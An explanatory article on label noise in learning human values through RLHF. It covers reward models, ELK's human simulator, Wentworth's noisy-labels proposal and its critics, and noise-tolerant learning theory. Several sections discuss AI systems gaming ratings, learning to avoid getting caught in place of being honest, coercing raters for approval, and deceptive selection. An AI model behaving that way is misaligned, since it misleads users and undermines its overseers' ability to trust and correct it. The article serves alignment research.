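# Label noise in learning human values: when a model learns the values and when it learns the annotators

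## What does a model learn from people's judgements of value?

Label noise is the mismatch between the labels people attach to examples and what those labels should convey. It matters for AI alignment because developers teach models values such as honesty or harmlessness largely by training them on people's judgements, such as which of two replies is better or whether a request is harmful. Some of these judgements are wrong. A model trained on them may learn the values behind them, or it may learn to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. It is hard to tell which has happened because both lead to the same answers on most examples.

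### How labels become a reward model

Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. Someone collects inputs, labels each with the right output, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the model gets an example wrong. Nobody writes out a rule for what counts as right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that has processed enough 19th-century romantic English poetry to recognise new poems in that style, although no one defined the style for it. The person who supplies a label is called the annotator, though sometimes another model stands in for the person.

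A language model learns a great deal before it is trained on any labels about values. In pretraining, developers feed it billions or trillions of pieces of text, and it learns to predict how text continues. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a deadline in internet gambling law. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Lambert thinks light further training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, labels about honesty select among things the model can already represent, rather than having to build an idea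 of honesty from nothing. The internet text used in pretraining contains plenty about both what is true and what people find convincing.

When a quality is hard to score, developers usually ask annotators to compare replies, because people find it easier to tell a good reply from a bad one than to write a good one. An annotator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one, and this choice is called a pairwise preference label. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

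The developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, a score r, for each reply. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of replies a and b into a probability that an annotator prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over the labelled pairs. If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected reply 2 points higher, the penalty is about 2.13, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Finally, developers train the language model itself to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

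### Two models that fit the same labels

Suppose annotators see 1,000 pairs of replies and pick the more honest one in each, where an honest reply claims no more than the system has grounds for. On one pair in ten, they make a slip because they are tired or misclick. They also tend to judge a confident reply more honest than one that admits doubt when they have no quick way to check, and this habit leads them to the wrong reply on 40 pairs.

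Now take two reward models. The honesty model always scores the more honest reply higher. The annotator model always scores higher the reply that annotators tend to call honest. They give the same verdict on 960 pairs, and differ on pairs like the last three here:

| The user asks | More honest reply | Less honest reply | Annotators usually pick | Do the models differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the system read an attached file, which it could not open | "No, the file would not open." | "I think I skimmed most of it." | the more honest | No |
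| whether a supplement prevents colds, on which trials disagree | "Trials disagree, so I can't say." | "Yes, it prevents colds." | the less honest | Yes |
| who wrote a certain line of verse | "I don't know." | a poet and a date, both invented | the less honest | Yes |
| for a summary of a report of which the system saw half | "This covers the first half only", then a summary | a smooth summary of the "whole" report | the less honest | Yes |

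The annotator model disagrees with the recorded labels only where an annotator slipped, so it matches 90% of them. The honesty model matches 90% of the labels on the 960 ordinary pairs and 10% on the other 40, or 86.8% overall. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, and in general it is s(1 − 2η), where s is the share of pairs on which the habit misleads annotators and η is the rate of slips. Someone who saw only the two accuracy figures would call both models decent and the annotator model slightly better.

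The numbers above are invented, but annotators do have this habit. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write replies in an authoritative tone and in a cautious one, without telling annotators about the difference. Crowdworkers marked 2.2% of the authoritative replies as factually wrong, while the researchers, who carefully checked a subset themselves, found errors in 24.6%. For the cautious replies the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers missed errors in both groups and found fewer in the authoritative replies, which actually had more, although their instructions told them to look facts up. The researchers admit that they are not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but a gap of more than 20 points is large enough to allow for a fair amount of bias.

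Annotators may be reacting to expressions of doubt more than to emphasis. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines, they chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones, and they marked down hedging. "Confident" in the running example is best read as "unhedged".

### Slips, habits and shared habits

*Label noise* is any difference between the recorded labels and the values they should convey. The example contains two kinds, which behave very differently.

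The slips are *random noise*, meaning that nothing about a pair of replies helps predict whether the annotator will misclick on it. The noise rate, η, is the probability that random noise flips a label, and here it is 0.1. At η = 0.5, a label with two options carries no information.

The preference for unhedged replies is a *systematic error*, because anyone who knows about it can predict the mistake from the pair of replies. Reply length is another common source of systematic error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer reply matches about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, two collections of people's choices between model replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of that difference is surely legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better, and this is part of why systematic error is hard to isolate.

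If one annotator always favours replies that flatter her politics, her systematic error will show up as disagreement with the other annotators. A *shared error*, in which all or most annotators make the same mistake on the same items, produces little or no disagreement, so agreement among annotators does not rule it out.

Suppose five annotators label every pair, making independent slips, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Slips then change fewer than 1 label in 100, down from 1 in 10. On the 40 troublesome pairs, the majority favours the unhedged reply more than 99% of the time. The honesty model matches 95.2% of the labels and the annotator model 99.1%, so the gap widens from 3.2 points to 3.9. The cleaner labels are therefore better evidence for the wrong model. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued from this worry that noisy labels might be safer than accurate ones.

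### Why a perfect predictor of labels is a model of the labelling process

The training objective itself shows where all this leads. Suppose a fraction p of annotators would choose reply a over reply b, and the reward model predicts that choice with probability q. Its average penalty on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the difference between the two scores towards log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that an annotator picks a. Honesty appears nowhere in that expression. It enters only through p, so only to the extent that it moves annotators.

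In the table, nine annotators in ten choose "No, the file would not open", so the best-fitting reward model scores this honest reply about 2.2 points higher than the alternative. Because of a systematic error, nine in ten also choose "Yes, it prevents colds", so the model scores this false reply about 2.2 points higher too. More random noise would shrink both differences (to about 0.4 at η = 0.4) but would not change which reply scores higher in either pair.

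The reward model converges on a model of the *labelling process*, meaning everything that produces the recorded labels: the annotators, their beliefs and biases, their instructions, and the interface they work in. These parts can conflict. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to apply a set of preferences follow the instructions or their own values. A good enough predictor of labels would have to capture whichever they follow.

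For most of training, a reward model gets closer to the values as it gets more accurate on the labels. In the example, a model that improves from 50% to 86.8% accuracy on fresh single labels may only be getting better at recognising honesty. But the honesty model gets no higher than 86.8%, so any model that does better must match the annotators rather than honesty on some of the 40 pairs.

Forty pairs in a thousand might be tolerable if the reward model only graded a fixed set of replies, but developers use it to train a language model, and that training raises the probability of whatever scores well. Wherever an invented answer outscores an admission of ignorance, training makes the invented answer more likely. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this. At a given level of rated quality, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than the other models they tested. They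 call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Real reward models match neither of the two idealised ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models, all trained on the same open preference dataset, with human judges. The models favoured replies that agreed with the user about as much as people did, but they favoured the worse reply much more often than people did when it contained jargon or vague statements. A model can reproduce one of its annotators' errors fairly closely and still make others much more often than the annotators do.

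### The human simulator and the direct translator

The standard names for the two idealised models come from a report on a different problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge its plans by looking at the predicted video. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it on its pedestal. A system that predicts the video correctly must in some sense have registered the theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore propose training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using human answers as labels.

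Two reporters could come out of this. The *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms, so that its answers match what a person should believe. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and answers with that. When the diamond is safe, both say yes. When someone has hacked the camera, the direct translator says no and the human simulator still says yes, as a side-by-side comparison in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows. (The center is the research group that published the original report.)

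In the honesty example, the annotator model corresponds to the human simulator. It may well encode the fact that trials of the supplement gave conflicting results, because its pretraining data covered them. It still scores "Yes, it prevents colds" higher, because an annotator would.

The report gives two separate reasons to expect a human simulator. The first is error in the labels. If the people ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower training penalty than the direct translator, which does not. The second applies even when the labels are perfect. Both reporters then get the same penalty, so the outcome depends on the *inductive bias* of the training method, its tendency to settle on one solution among several that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues worry mainly about inductive bias and discuss errors in the data in an appendix. They grant there that any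 systematic error could favour the simulator, but they see promising ways to remove or tolerate such errors. They also argue that a training method biased towards the direct translator would still work with a small amount of error, though it is hard to say how much before anyone has such a method.

### Whose values count as intended?

Whether the diamond is in the vault has a definite answer, but most questions of value, such as which reply is more honest, are less settled. If a reply leaves out an upsetting detail, one careful reader might find it honest and another might find it evasive. So the standard for calling a label an error could be one person's considered view, the view of some group, or an ideal that no actual annotator fully applies.

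*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotation responses express no real preference. If so, a model has no preference to learn from those labels. The word "value" is also ambiguous, because in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward.

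*Intended values* can be defined neutrally as whatever the people who commission the labels mean them to convey, on any of these readings, as distinct from what annotators record. What counts as noise then depends on which reading they choose. If a developer wants honesty as the average user would judge it, and the average user also sees hedging as evasion, then the labels on the 40 pairs are correct and the annotator model has learned what the developer asked for.

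## Why might noisy labels be safer than accurate ones?

If a developer wants a model to learn honesty itself rather than the annotators' idea of it, cleaner labels can make matters worse, as the majority vote of five annotators did in the honesty example. John Wentworth considered the reverse in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether AI systems might come to share human values without special effort from researchers. If clean labels expose the annotators' habits, noisy enough labels might hide them, and a model trained on the noisy labels might learn the values instead. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working.

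### A proxy for the proxy

Wentworth starts from the claim that any data on what people want, however it is collected, is at best a proxy for what they value. By Goodhart's law, a system that optimises hard for a proxy tends to produce things that score well but lack what the proxy stood for.

His workaround is to "assume the data is crap", meaning so noisy that real human values are consistent with it. Suppose the annotators in the honesty example slip on four pairs in ten instead of one in ten. On the 40 pairs where their habit misleads them, the labels then favor the annotator model by about 24 to 16, where before they favored it by about 36 to 4. In roughly 7% of such datasets, the honesty model would match more of these labels than the annotator model. On the other 960 pairs, where the two models agree, about 576 labels still match them, well above the 480 expected from coin flips. The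 labels are therefore still strong evidence that annotators care about honesty, but only weak evidence that they dislike hedging.

Wentworth points out that very noisy labels also fit many other rules, including the labelling process, which he doesn't want the model to learn. He therefore relies on pretraining to steer training towards the values.

Wentworth first imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could say where. The same goes for the trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks develop compact representations of trees, sometimes in a single artificial neuron. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and drops details such as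 the exact pattern of the bark. A network has too little capacity to track every detail, so it relies on summaries like this. He thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and he gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values.

Training on labels then starts from a model that already represents human values, and the model scores well by using that representation directly. It would score slightly better by learning how annotators depart from those values, but if the labels are noisy enough, training never finds that improvement. The system then ends up using its model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

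Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives a comparison in his review of the essay. Someone who doesn't speak your language points to one power outlet, then another. You assume they mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both descriptions fit. Two examples are enough because one concept comes to mind much sooner than the other.

### A range that may not exist

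The labels must be good enough for training to pick out the values, but bad enough that it can't pick out the details of the labelling process. The *usable range* for noisy labels lies between these limits. Wentworth calls it a window and says it "may not even exist".

He expects most training objectives in use to miss it, because they are so far from human values that even a little data separates the two. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. But this favours systems that look right to the developers, so the proxy problem returns in the developers' own choices. He names deception as the main way the path would fail, meaning that training and selection have shaped a system to look as if it works, whether or not it "intends" anything.

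Wentworth gives this kind of training a 10–20% chance of success, given a simple representation of values. Multiplying by his 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He puts the chance at perhaps half that in the long term, when AI systems would have to align their own successors. These figures are his own judgements and aren't based on measurement. Although nobody could be sure the training had worked, he still finds the path attractive because success would be unusually complete. The system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, so small errors wouldn't grow as it designed the next system.

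In the honesty example, the range exists only if a model needs fewer labels to learn honesty than to learn what annotators call honest. Most objections to Wentworth are about that comparison.

### Pretraining helps both models

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning and alignment, restated the argument in a review of *Alignment By Default* without mentioning natural abstractions in neural networks. In Kosoy's version, a learner receives a constant stream of observations but only an occasional label. Learning a complicated rule from scratch takes many labels, but a few are enough if the rule is short to state in terms of what the learner has already worked out from its observations. Pretraining therefore lowers the *sample complexity* of learning human values, which is the number of labeled examples required. Kosoy is confident that someone could make this rigorous.

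Her version is easier to defend than Wentworth's, but it only covers the lower limit of the usable range. A model pretrained on a lot of internet sales advice and complaints about experts who won't commit may need very few labels to settle on "sounds sure of itself". If pretraining makes the annotators' habits as easy to learn as honesty, the range gets no wider.

Kosoy herself objects that pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed but not to zero, so someone still has to assume how the labels relate to the values, and that assumption can still be wrong. She also objects that a learner may get the values wrong even if it predicts everything observable correctly. In her example, it could predict a user's behaviour from the hypothesis that the user has completely alien values and is only pretending to be human.

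Kosoy also worries about *malign hypotheses*, learned models that contain an agent with goals of its own. Such an agent could predict accurately until a wrong answer served its goals. Wentworth replied that the agent would lose influence each time it departed from its best prediction, and would eventually have none unless something in the environment helped it regain some. Kosoy answered that it might need only one irreversible act. Noisy labels don't obviously help with this problem.

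### Are human values a single concept?

Byrnes accepts that different learning systems tend to arrive at similar concepts, though he thinks this depends on the learning method as well as on the world. But he sees problems with two possible meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. He argues that this can't be much of a natural abstraction, because he wouldn't recognise it if he saw ten examples. The second is what people mean when they use the term. A language model will certainly have that concept, and labels may hardly be needed to find it, but he calls it a "mess of contradictory and incoherent things". He expects that an AI maximising "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video would make a great show of virtue but do little good.

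Wentworth conceded much of this in his replies to Byrnes and Kosoy. He was fairly confident only that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less sure about values themselves, since they vary between cultures far more than the notion of a tree does. His argument can still hold if values are short to describe for a system that already has concepts for the things people care about.

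It's easier to believe this of a single value than of all values together. "Honest" has a fairly coherent meaning, and people who disagree about hard cases agree about most others. Byrnes himself thinks the essay's sound idea is to build an AI's motives from abstract concepts, such as following human norms. He thinks Wentworth's 10% estimate is much too high, and expects any success to come from people learning, by trial and error, to choose the right concepts and notice when those concepts fail.

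In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that AI systems don't think in the same concepts as people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that the two disagree because Yudkowsky "basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis". If Yudkowsky is right, labels of any quality would fail to pick out the human concept, because the model wouldn't contain it.

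### Errors with a short description

In item 20 of his list, Yudkowsky writes that people who rate AI outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts those errors. A system that learned the ratings accurately would therefore learn a wrong description of what people want. He presents this as a fact about the world that no better learning method could avoid.

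Errors that are "compactly describable" are a problem for Wentworth's proposal because noise hides a complicated pattern much better than a simple one. If annotators' errors came from hundreds of unrelated quirks, a model would need a great many labels to learn them, and moderate noise might prevent it from doing so. But "annotators prefer replies that don't hedge" is a very short rule. Honesty may also be simple to state for a model that already has the concept, so item 20 doesn't prove that the usable range of noise is empty, though it does give a reason to expect a narrow one.

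Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising what human raters reward "kills them". This claim is about what would happen if a system did both, not about whether training on human labels would produce one.

### What heavy training rewards

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between Wentworth and Eli Tyre, Tyre asked why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that a model that was only slightly off everywhere would be fine, but he thought human ratings were wildly wrong in many situations. He began with familiar examples. Someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, yet the lines make up perhaps 30% of their memory of the day. People are also bad at predicting how much a long commute will bother them. A system that optimised for what people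 say about their happiness would inherit these errors.

He thought an AI would probably form a concept of human happiness much like ours, even without labels. But he thought its planning was unlikely to aim at that concept after a decent amount of training on ratings. Wherever happiness and high ratings differ during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so he expected training to produce a system that aims at its own concept of the rating process.

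Labelling the worst outcomes as bad may not prevent them. Tyre pointed out that if a simulated AI forced its raters into suits that made them press the thumbs-up button, the people running the simulation would mark that down heavily. Wentworth answered that an AI aimed at ratings would therefore behave well in the simulation, because the real raters are outside it and would disapprove. Once the AI could reach the real raters, the same aim would give it a reason to force them into the suits, since it would have learned from the labels what real raters punish, not that the act is wrong.

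Wentworth's position in the dialogue is compatible with his 2020 essay. The essay describes a lucky case in which training stops short of the highest-scoring solution, and the dialogue describes what he expects when training pushes harder. He still allows for a version of the lucky case in the dialogue, where the AI's planning happens to attach to the intended concept instead of the labels. On his account, noise could help only by making the highest-scoring solution so hard to find that training stops short of it.

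If the raters knew everything, ratings and happiness would never differ in training, so training would no longer push the model towards ratings. Wentworth noted that, as with the perfect labels that Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered, something else, such as which concept is simpler, would then have to determine what the model learns.

### Can enough examples pin the concept down?

Tyre was not fully persuaded. He admitted that his idea of happiness is fuzzy, but he doesn't need an AI to match it exactly. He suggested that the labels on a trillion varied examples might "bound a volume" in the space of possible concepts and rule out every version that would horrify him. For instance, the examples would have to keep the AI from filling the world with beings that behaved happily but felt nothing. They could leave open whether happy people can be computer emulations, because he wouldn't mind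 if the AI decided they could.

He also noticed that his hope depends on the AI generalising by the right amount. From examples about stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it should learn not to violate anyone's bodily autonomy. If it generalises too little, it may conclude that knives with pine handles are forbidden and knives with birch handles are fine. If it generalises too much, it may explain all the examples as products of a rating process and aim at that process instead. The breadth of generalisation, like the amount of noise, therefore has to fall within a usable range.

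Tyre thought the middle was reachable because of the order in which an AI learns. Early in training, an AI has no detailed picture of its raters, and "don't hurt people" is a much easier idea to learn. Simple rules like that might still be part of its motives later. Wentworth replied that an AI is general mostly to the extent that it plans using a model of the world, so simple learned urges should matter less in more capable systems, though he allowed that this depends on how the systems develop. Tyre thought the argument was reasonable, but said GPT-4 had made him put less weight on arguments about what AI will obviously be like.

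In Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, Simplicia finds the argument from rating errors plausible "as philosophy" but challenges it with experimental evidence. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should cause anything worse than a small drop in performance. Doomimir never gets to answer, but in the comments Wentworth gave item 20 as the standard reply.

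The reply works because the digits result depends on the correct label being the most common one. On the 40 troublesome pairs in the honesty example, annotators choose the less honest response nine times in ten, so a network that reliably learns the most common label will learn the wrong one. Robustness to noise protects a model from annotators' slips but not from an error they share. Simplicia still has a point that the problem is small, since such pairs are only 4% of the data, though their share would grow once a language model was trained to score well on the reward model.

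Simplicia has better evidence that training can find an intended rule at all. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new cases than fit them and generalise. Counting alone would suggest that networks always fail on new cases, but they don't. Researchers have also looked inside small networks trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 11 + 3 makes 2, and found methods that work for the rest, though those networks had correct labels. Doomimir objects that messier tasks won't have one natural solution. Simplicia also mentions a game-playing system trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of to the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct it. Doomimir replies that someone has to foresee the confusion first. To train honesty this way, a developer would need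 to know that hedging misleads annotators, and then find people who could label the affected pairs correctly.

Davis replied to Wentworth in the comments with a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015. Suppose a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A system that predicts what a human labeller would answer might label it an apple, but one that labels videos using the sort of model a human has in mind would not. Christiano suggested that a search for short programs would tend to find the first system, and a search for small circuits the second. Davis concluded that which one training produces is a complicated empirical question that an argument about perfect learning and perfect maximisation can't settle.

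### The same trade-off in reinforcement learning

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes returned to the subject and considered a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. One process updates its beliefs about the world, while another updates its desires to match a reward function. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI may eventually want to extract approval by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and the obvious remedy is to stop updating the desires at some point.

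However, stopping makes the AI's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, so they are harder to predict. More seriously, those desires rest on fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing". People consult their own moral reactions to judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing. An AI without those reactions has only a bundle of associations, and may extend the concept in ways that people would find plainly wrong. So a model could fall within Wentworth's usable range and learn the intended concept, but still misapply it in situations unlike any in training.

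Byrnes reads the 2020 essay as describing ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns a simple, correct pattern first and the flaws in the data later, so noise or early stopping preserves the correct pattern. He doubts that the wanted concept is the simpler one. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He is "pretty sure" that an AI would learn "don't get caught" first, because people show annoyance as soon as they catch it misleading them. In that case the model is wrong from its first update, and neither noise nor early stopping can help.

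His alternative is to block some updates and allow others. He suggests that human compassion may work this way, with people learning it in the presence of others and not unlearning it when they are alone. He doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AI.

Neither Byrnes nor Tyre has measurements of the order in which an AI would learn these things. Tyre expects it to learn "don't hurt people" before it forms any detailed picture of the raters, and Byrnes expects it to learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead". Both could be right, because a rater can usually see when someone gets hurt but, by definition, misses a successful deception. If so, noisy labels would be more promising for teaching an AI not to injure people than for teaching it honesty.

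## How much noise would it take, in theory?

Wentworth's proposal needs labels noisy enough to hide the annotators' habits but not the values. Whether such a noise rate exists depends on how many labels a learner needs to tell two rules apart when some of the labels are wrong. Learning theorists have studied this since the 1980s and know quite precisely how many more labels a learner needs when the noise is random. A short calculation of the same kind suggests that adding random noise only has the effect of making the dataset smaller.

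### Learning from randomly flipped labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by their appearance. During training, inspectors search every traveller and report the result. They may miss a smuggler's contraband, or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The probability of a wrong report, η, is the same for every traveller, so the noise is purely random.

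Suppose the official tries out a rule that is wrong about a share a of travellers. The rule disagrees with a report when one of them is wrong and the other is right, which happens at the rate

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + a(1 − 2η)

For the correct rule, a is zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the reports, and every other rule disagrees with more. Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore works at any noise rate below one half, given enough reports. At η = 0.1, a rule that is wrong about 5% of travellers disagrees with 14% of the reports, and the correct rule disagrees with 10%. At η = 0.45, the same rules disagree with 45.5% and 45%, so the official needs far more reports to tell them apart.

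To detect a gap half as wide, a learner needs about four times as many labels. The gap here is a(1 − 2η), so the number of labels grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². For N candidate rules and a probability f of failure, the argument in Angluin and Laird's proof gives a sufficient number of

2 ln(2N/f) / (a²(1 − 2η)²)

N appears only inside a logarithm, so a learner can consider a great many rules with few extra labels. By the formula, the learner needs 1.6 times as many labels at η = 0.1 as at η = 0, about 6 times as many at 0.3, 100 times at 0.45 and 2,500 times at 0.49. It doesn't have to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules.

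Every learning method needs more labels as the noise increases. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, Gentile and Helmbold (1998) divide the information a learner needs to identify the right rule by the information one noisy label carries. The result is the minimum number of labels any method needs. A label with two options carries at most 0.53 bits at a noise rate η of 0.1, 0.12 bits at 0.3 and 0.007 bits at 0.45. As η approaches one half, this amount shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2η)².

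Even with enough labels, finding the rule may take too much computation. Angluin and Laird prove that minimising disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only list features an item must have, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But there are efficient methods for most of the kinds of rule that theorists study. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) restricts a learner to proportions over large samples, so that no single wrong label can affect it much. He shows that practically every kind of rule with an efficient learner for clean labels also has one that works when nearly half the labels are wrong at random. The notable exception is parity, where the answer depends on whether an item has an odd or even number of certain features.

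The same factor appears in modern preference training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. They adjust the training objective to cancel the average effect of random flips. For a simplified type of model and a known flip rate η, they prove that the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. Keeping this limit at its noise-free value therefore takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

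Like a reward model, ordinary DPO without the adjustment learns weaker preferences but not reversed ones. According to a theorem in *ROPO* (2024), if annotators would prefer a reply with probability P and each label is randomly flipped with probability η, the best-fitting model predicts P + (1 − 2P)η. At η = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66%.

### When annotators usually get an item wrong

These guarantees fail if the chance of an error depends on the item. Angluin and Laird give a small example with two kinds of item, both of which should get the label "yes". One kind makes up 10% of the items, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The other makes up 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The correct rule, "always yes", disagrees with 49.2% of all labels. A rule that answers "no" for the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner with unlimited data chooses it, even though fewer than half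 of all labels are wrong.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general theory. For each item, they measure how strongly the noisy labels still favor the correct answer compared with clean labels, and call this *relative signal strength*. With two options, it is the distance of the noisy label's probability from one half, divided by the distance of the clean label's probability from one half. If the two probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, it is zero. In the honesty example, annotators make a mistake on one pair in ten, so the strength is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the 960 ordinary pairs. It is zero on the 40 pairs where a shared habit misleads them.

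Let s be the share of items where the signal is weak or absent, and κ the strength on the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that a learner which ignores the noise and simply fits the labels has an expected extra error of at most

s + (1/κ) × √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors

where n is the number of labels and V measures how flexible the learner's set of rules is. With purely random noise κ equals 1 − 2η, so the classical cost reappears in the second term, which more labels can shrink. They can't shrink the first. Zhu and colleagues also prove that with two options no method can guarantee an extra error below s/2, plus a term that shrinks with more data, unless it has information beyond the noisy labels. For the honesty example s is 4%, so the best possible guarantee lies between 2% and 4%.

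The limits differ by a factor of two because of what the learner knows. If it knew which 40 pairs were troublesome, but not the right answers, it could guess at random and get about half of them right. Without that information, ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case, which surprised the researchers.

They also prove that the condition behind the handwritten-digits result holds in general. If every item has a definite right answer, noise leaves the best rule unchanged if and only if that answer stays the most common label on every item. With ten options, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong. With two options, the error rate must stay below one half on every item, not just on average.

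Errors chosen by an adversary do much more damage than random ones. Angluin and Laird report a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of rules, no method works once the adversary's error rate reaches the learner's target error rate. A learner with a target accuracy of 95% can tolerate random flips on 45% of labels but not malicious changes to 5% of examples. A habit shared by annotators resembles an adversary in that its errors fall on the same items every time, even though the annotators aren't trying to mislead anyone.

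### Calculating the usable range

None of these results shows how long a learner fits only the values before it also fits the annotators' errors. The following calculation estimates this for an ideal learner. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not a published result.

The learner is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it after every label. It knows the noise rate η. A hypothesis that takes one more bit to describe starts out half as probable. The learner compares three hypotheses by how well they predict the annotators' typical answer, meaning the answer they give when they don't slip:

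- A cruder concept, such as "the more polite reply is the more honest one", misses a share δ = 0.30 of the typical answers.
- The intended values miss a share ε = 0.05, because annotators share some errors. They cost C_V = 100 bits more to describe than the cruder concept.
- The full labelling process misses none of the typical answers and costs C_A = 2,000 bits more than the values.

Now take an item for which two hypotheses predict different answers. With probability 1 − η, the label matches the hypothesis that has the typical answer right, and multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 − η)/η. With probability η, the label shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction. On average, the label therefore supplies

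d(η) = (1 − 2η) × log₂((1 − η)/η)

bits of evidence. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a single label can supply more than one bit, and at η = 0.1 it supplies about 2.5.

The values and the labelling process differ on a share ε of items, so each new label favours the labelling process by ε·d bits on average. It makes up its 2,000-bit handicap after

n_A = C_A / (ε·d)

labels. The values predict a share δ − ε more of the typical answers than the cruder concept does, so they overtake it after

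n_V = C_V / ((δ − ε)·d)

labels. The usable range runs from n_V to n_A.

| Noise rate η | Values overtake the cruder concept (n_V) | Labelling process overtakes the values (n_A) | Most probable with 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158 | 15,800 | labelling process |
| 0.3 | 818 | 81,800 | values |
| 0.45 | 13,800 | 1.38 million | values |
| 0.49 | 347,000 | 34.7 million | cruder concept |

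The last column appears at first to support Wentworth. With 50,000 labels and a noise rate of 0.1, a developer gets a model of the annotators. If the developer raises the noise rate to 0.3 or 0.45, the result is a model of the values, but at 0.49 the labels are too noisy to learn even the values from. With this many labels, the values are the most probable hypothesis at any noise rate between about 0.25 and 0.47.

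The thresholds are averages, but chance moves them only a little. At η = 0.45, chance typically shifts the evidence for the labelling process by about 76 bits by the time that evidence totals 2,000 bits.

### Random noise works like a smaller dataset

Dividing one threshold by the other gives

n_A / n_V = (C_A/ε) / (C_V/(δ − ε)) = 40,000 / 400 = 100

At every noise rate, learning the labelling process takes 100 times as many labels as learning the values. More noise raises both thresholds by the same factor, so it does not widen the range.

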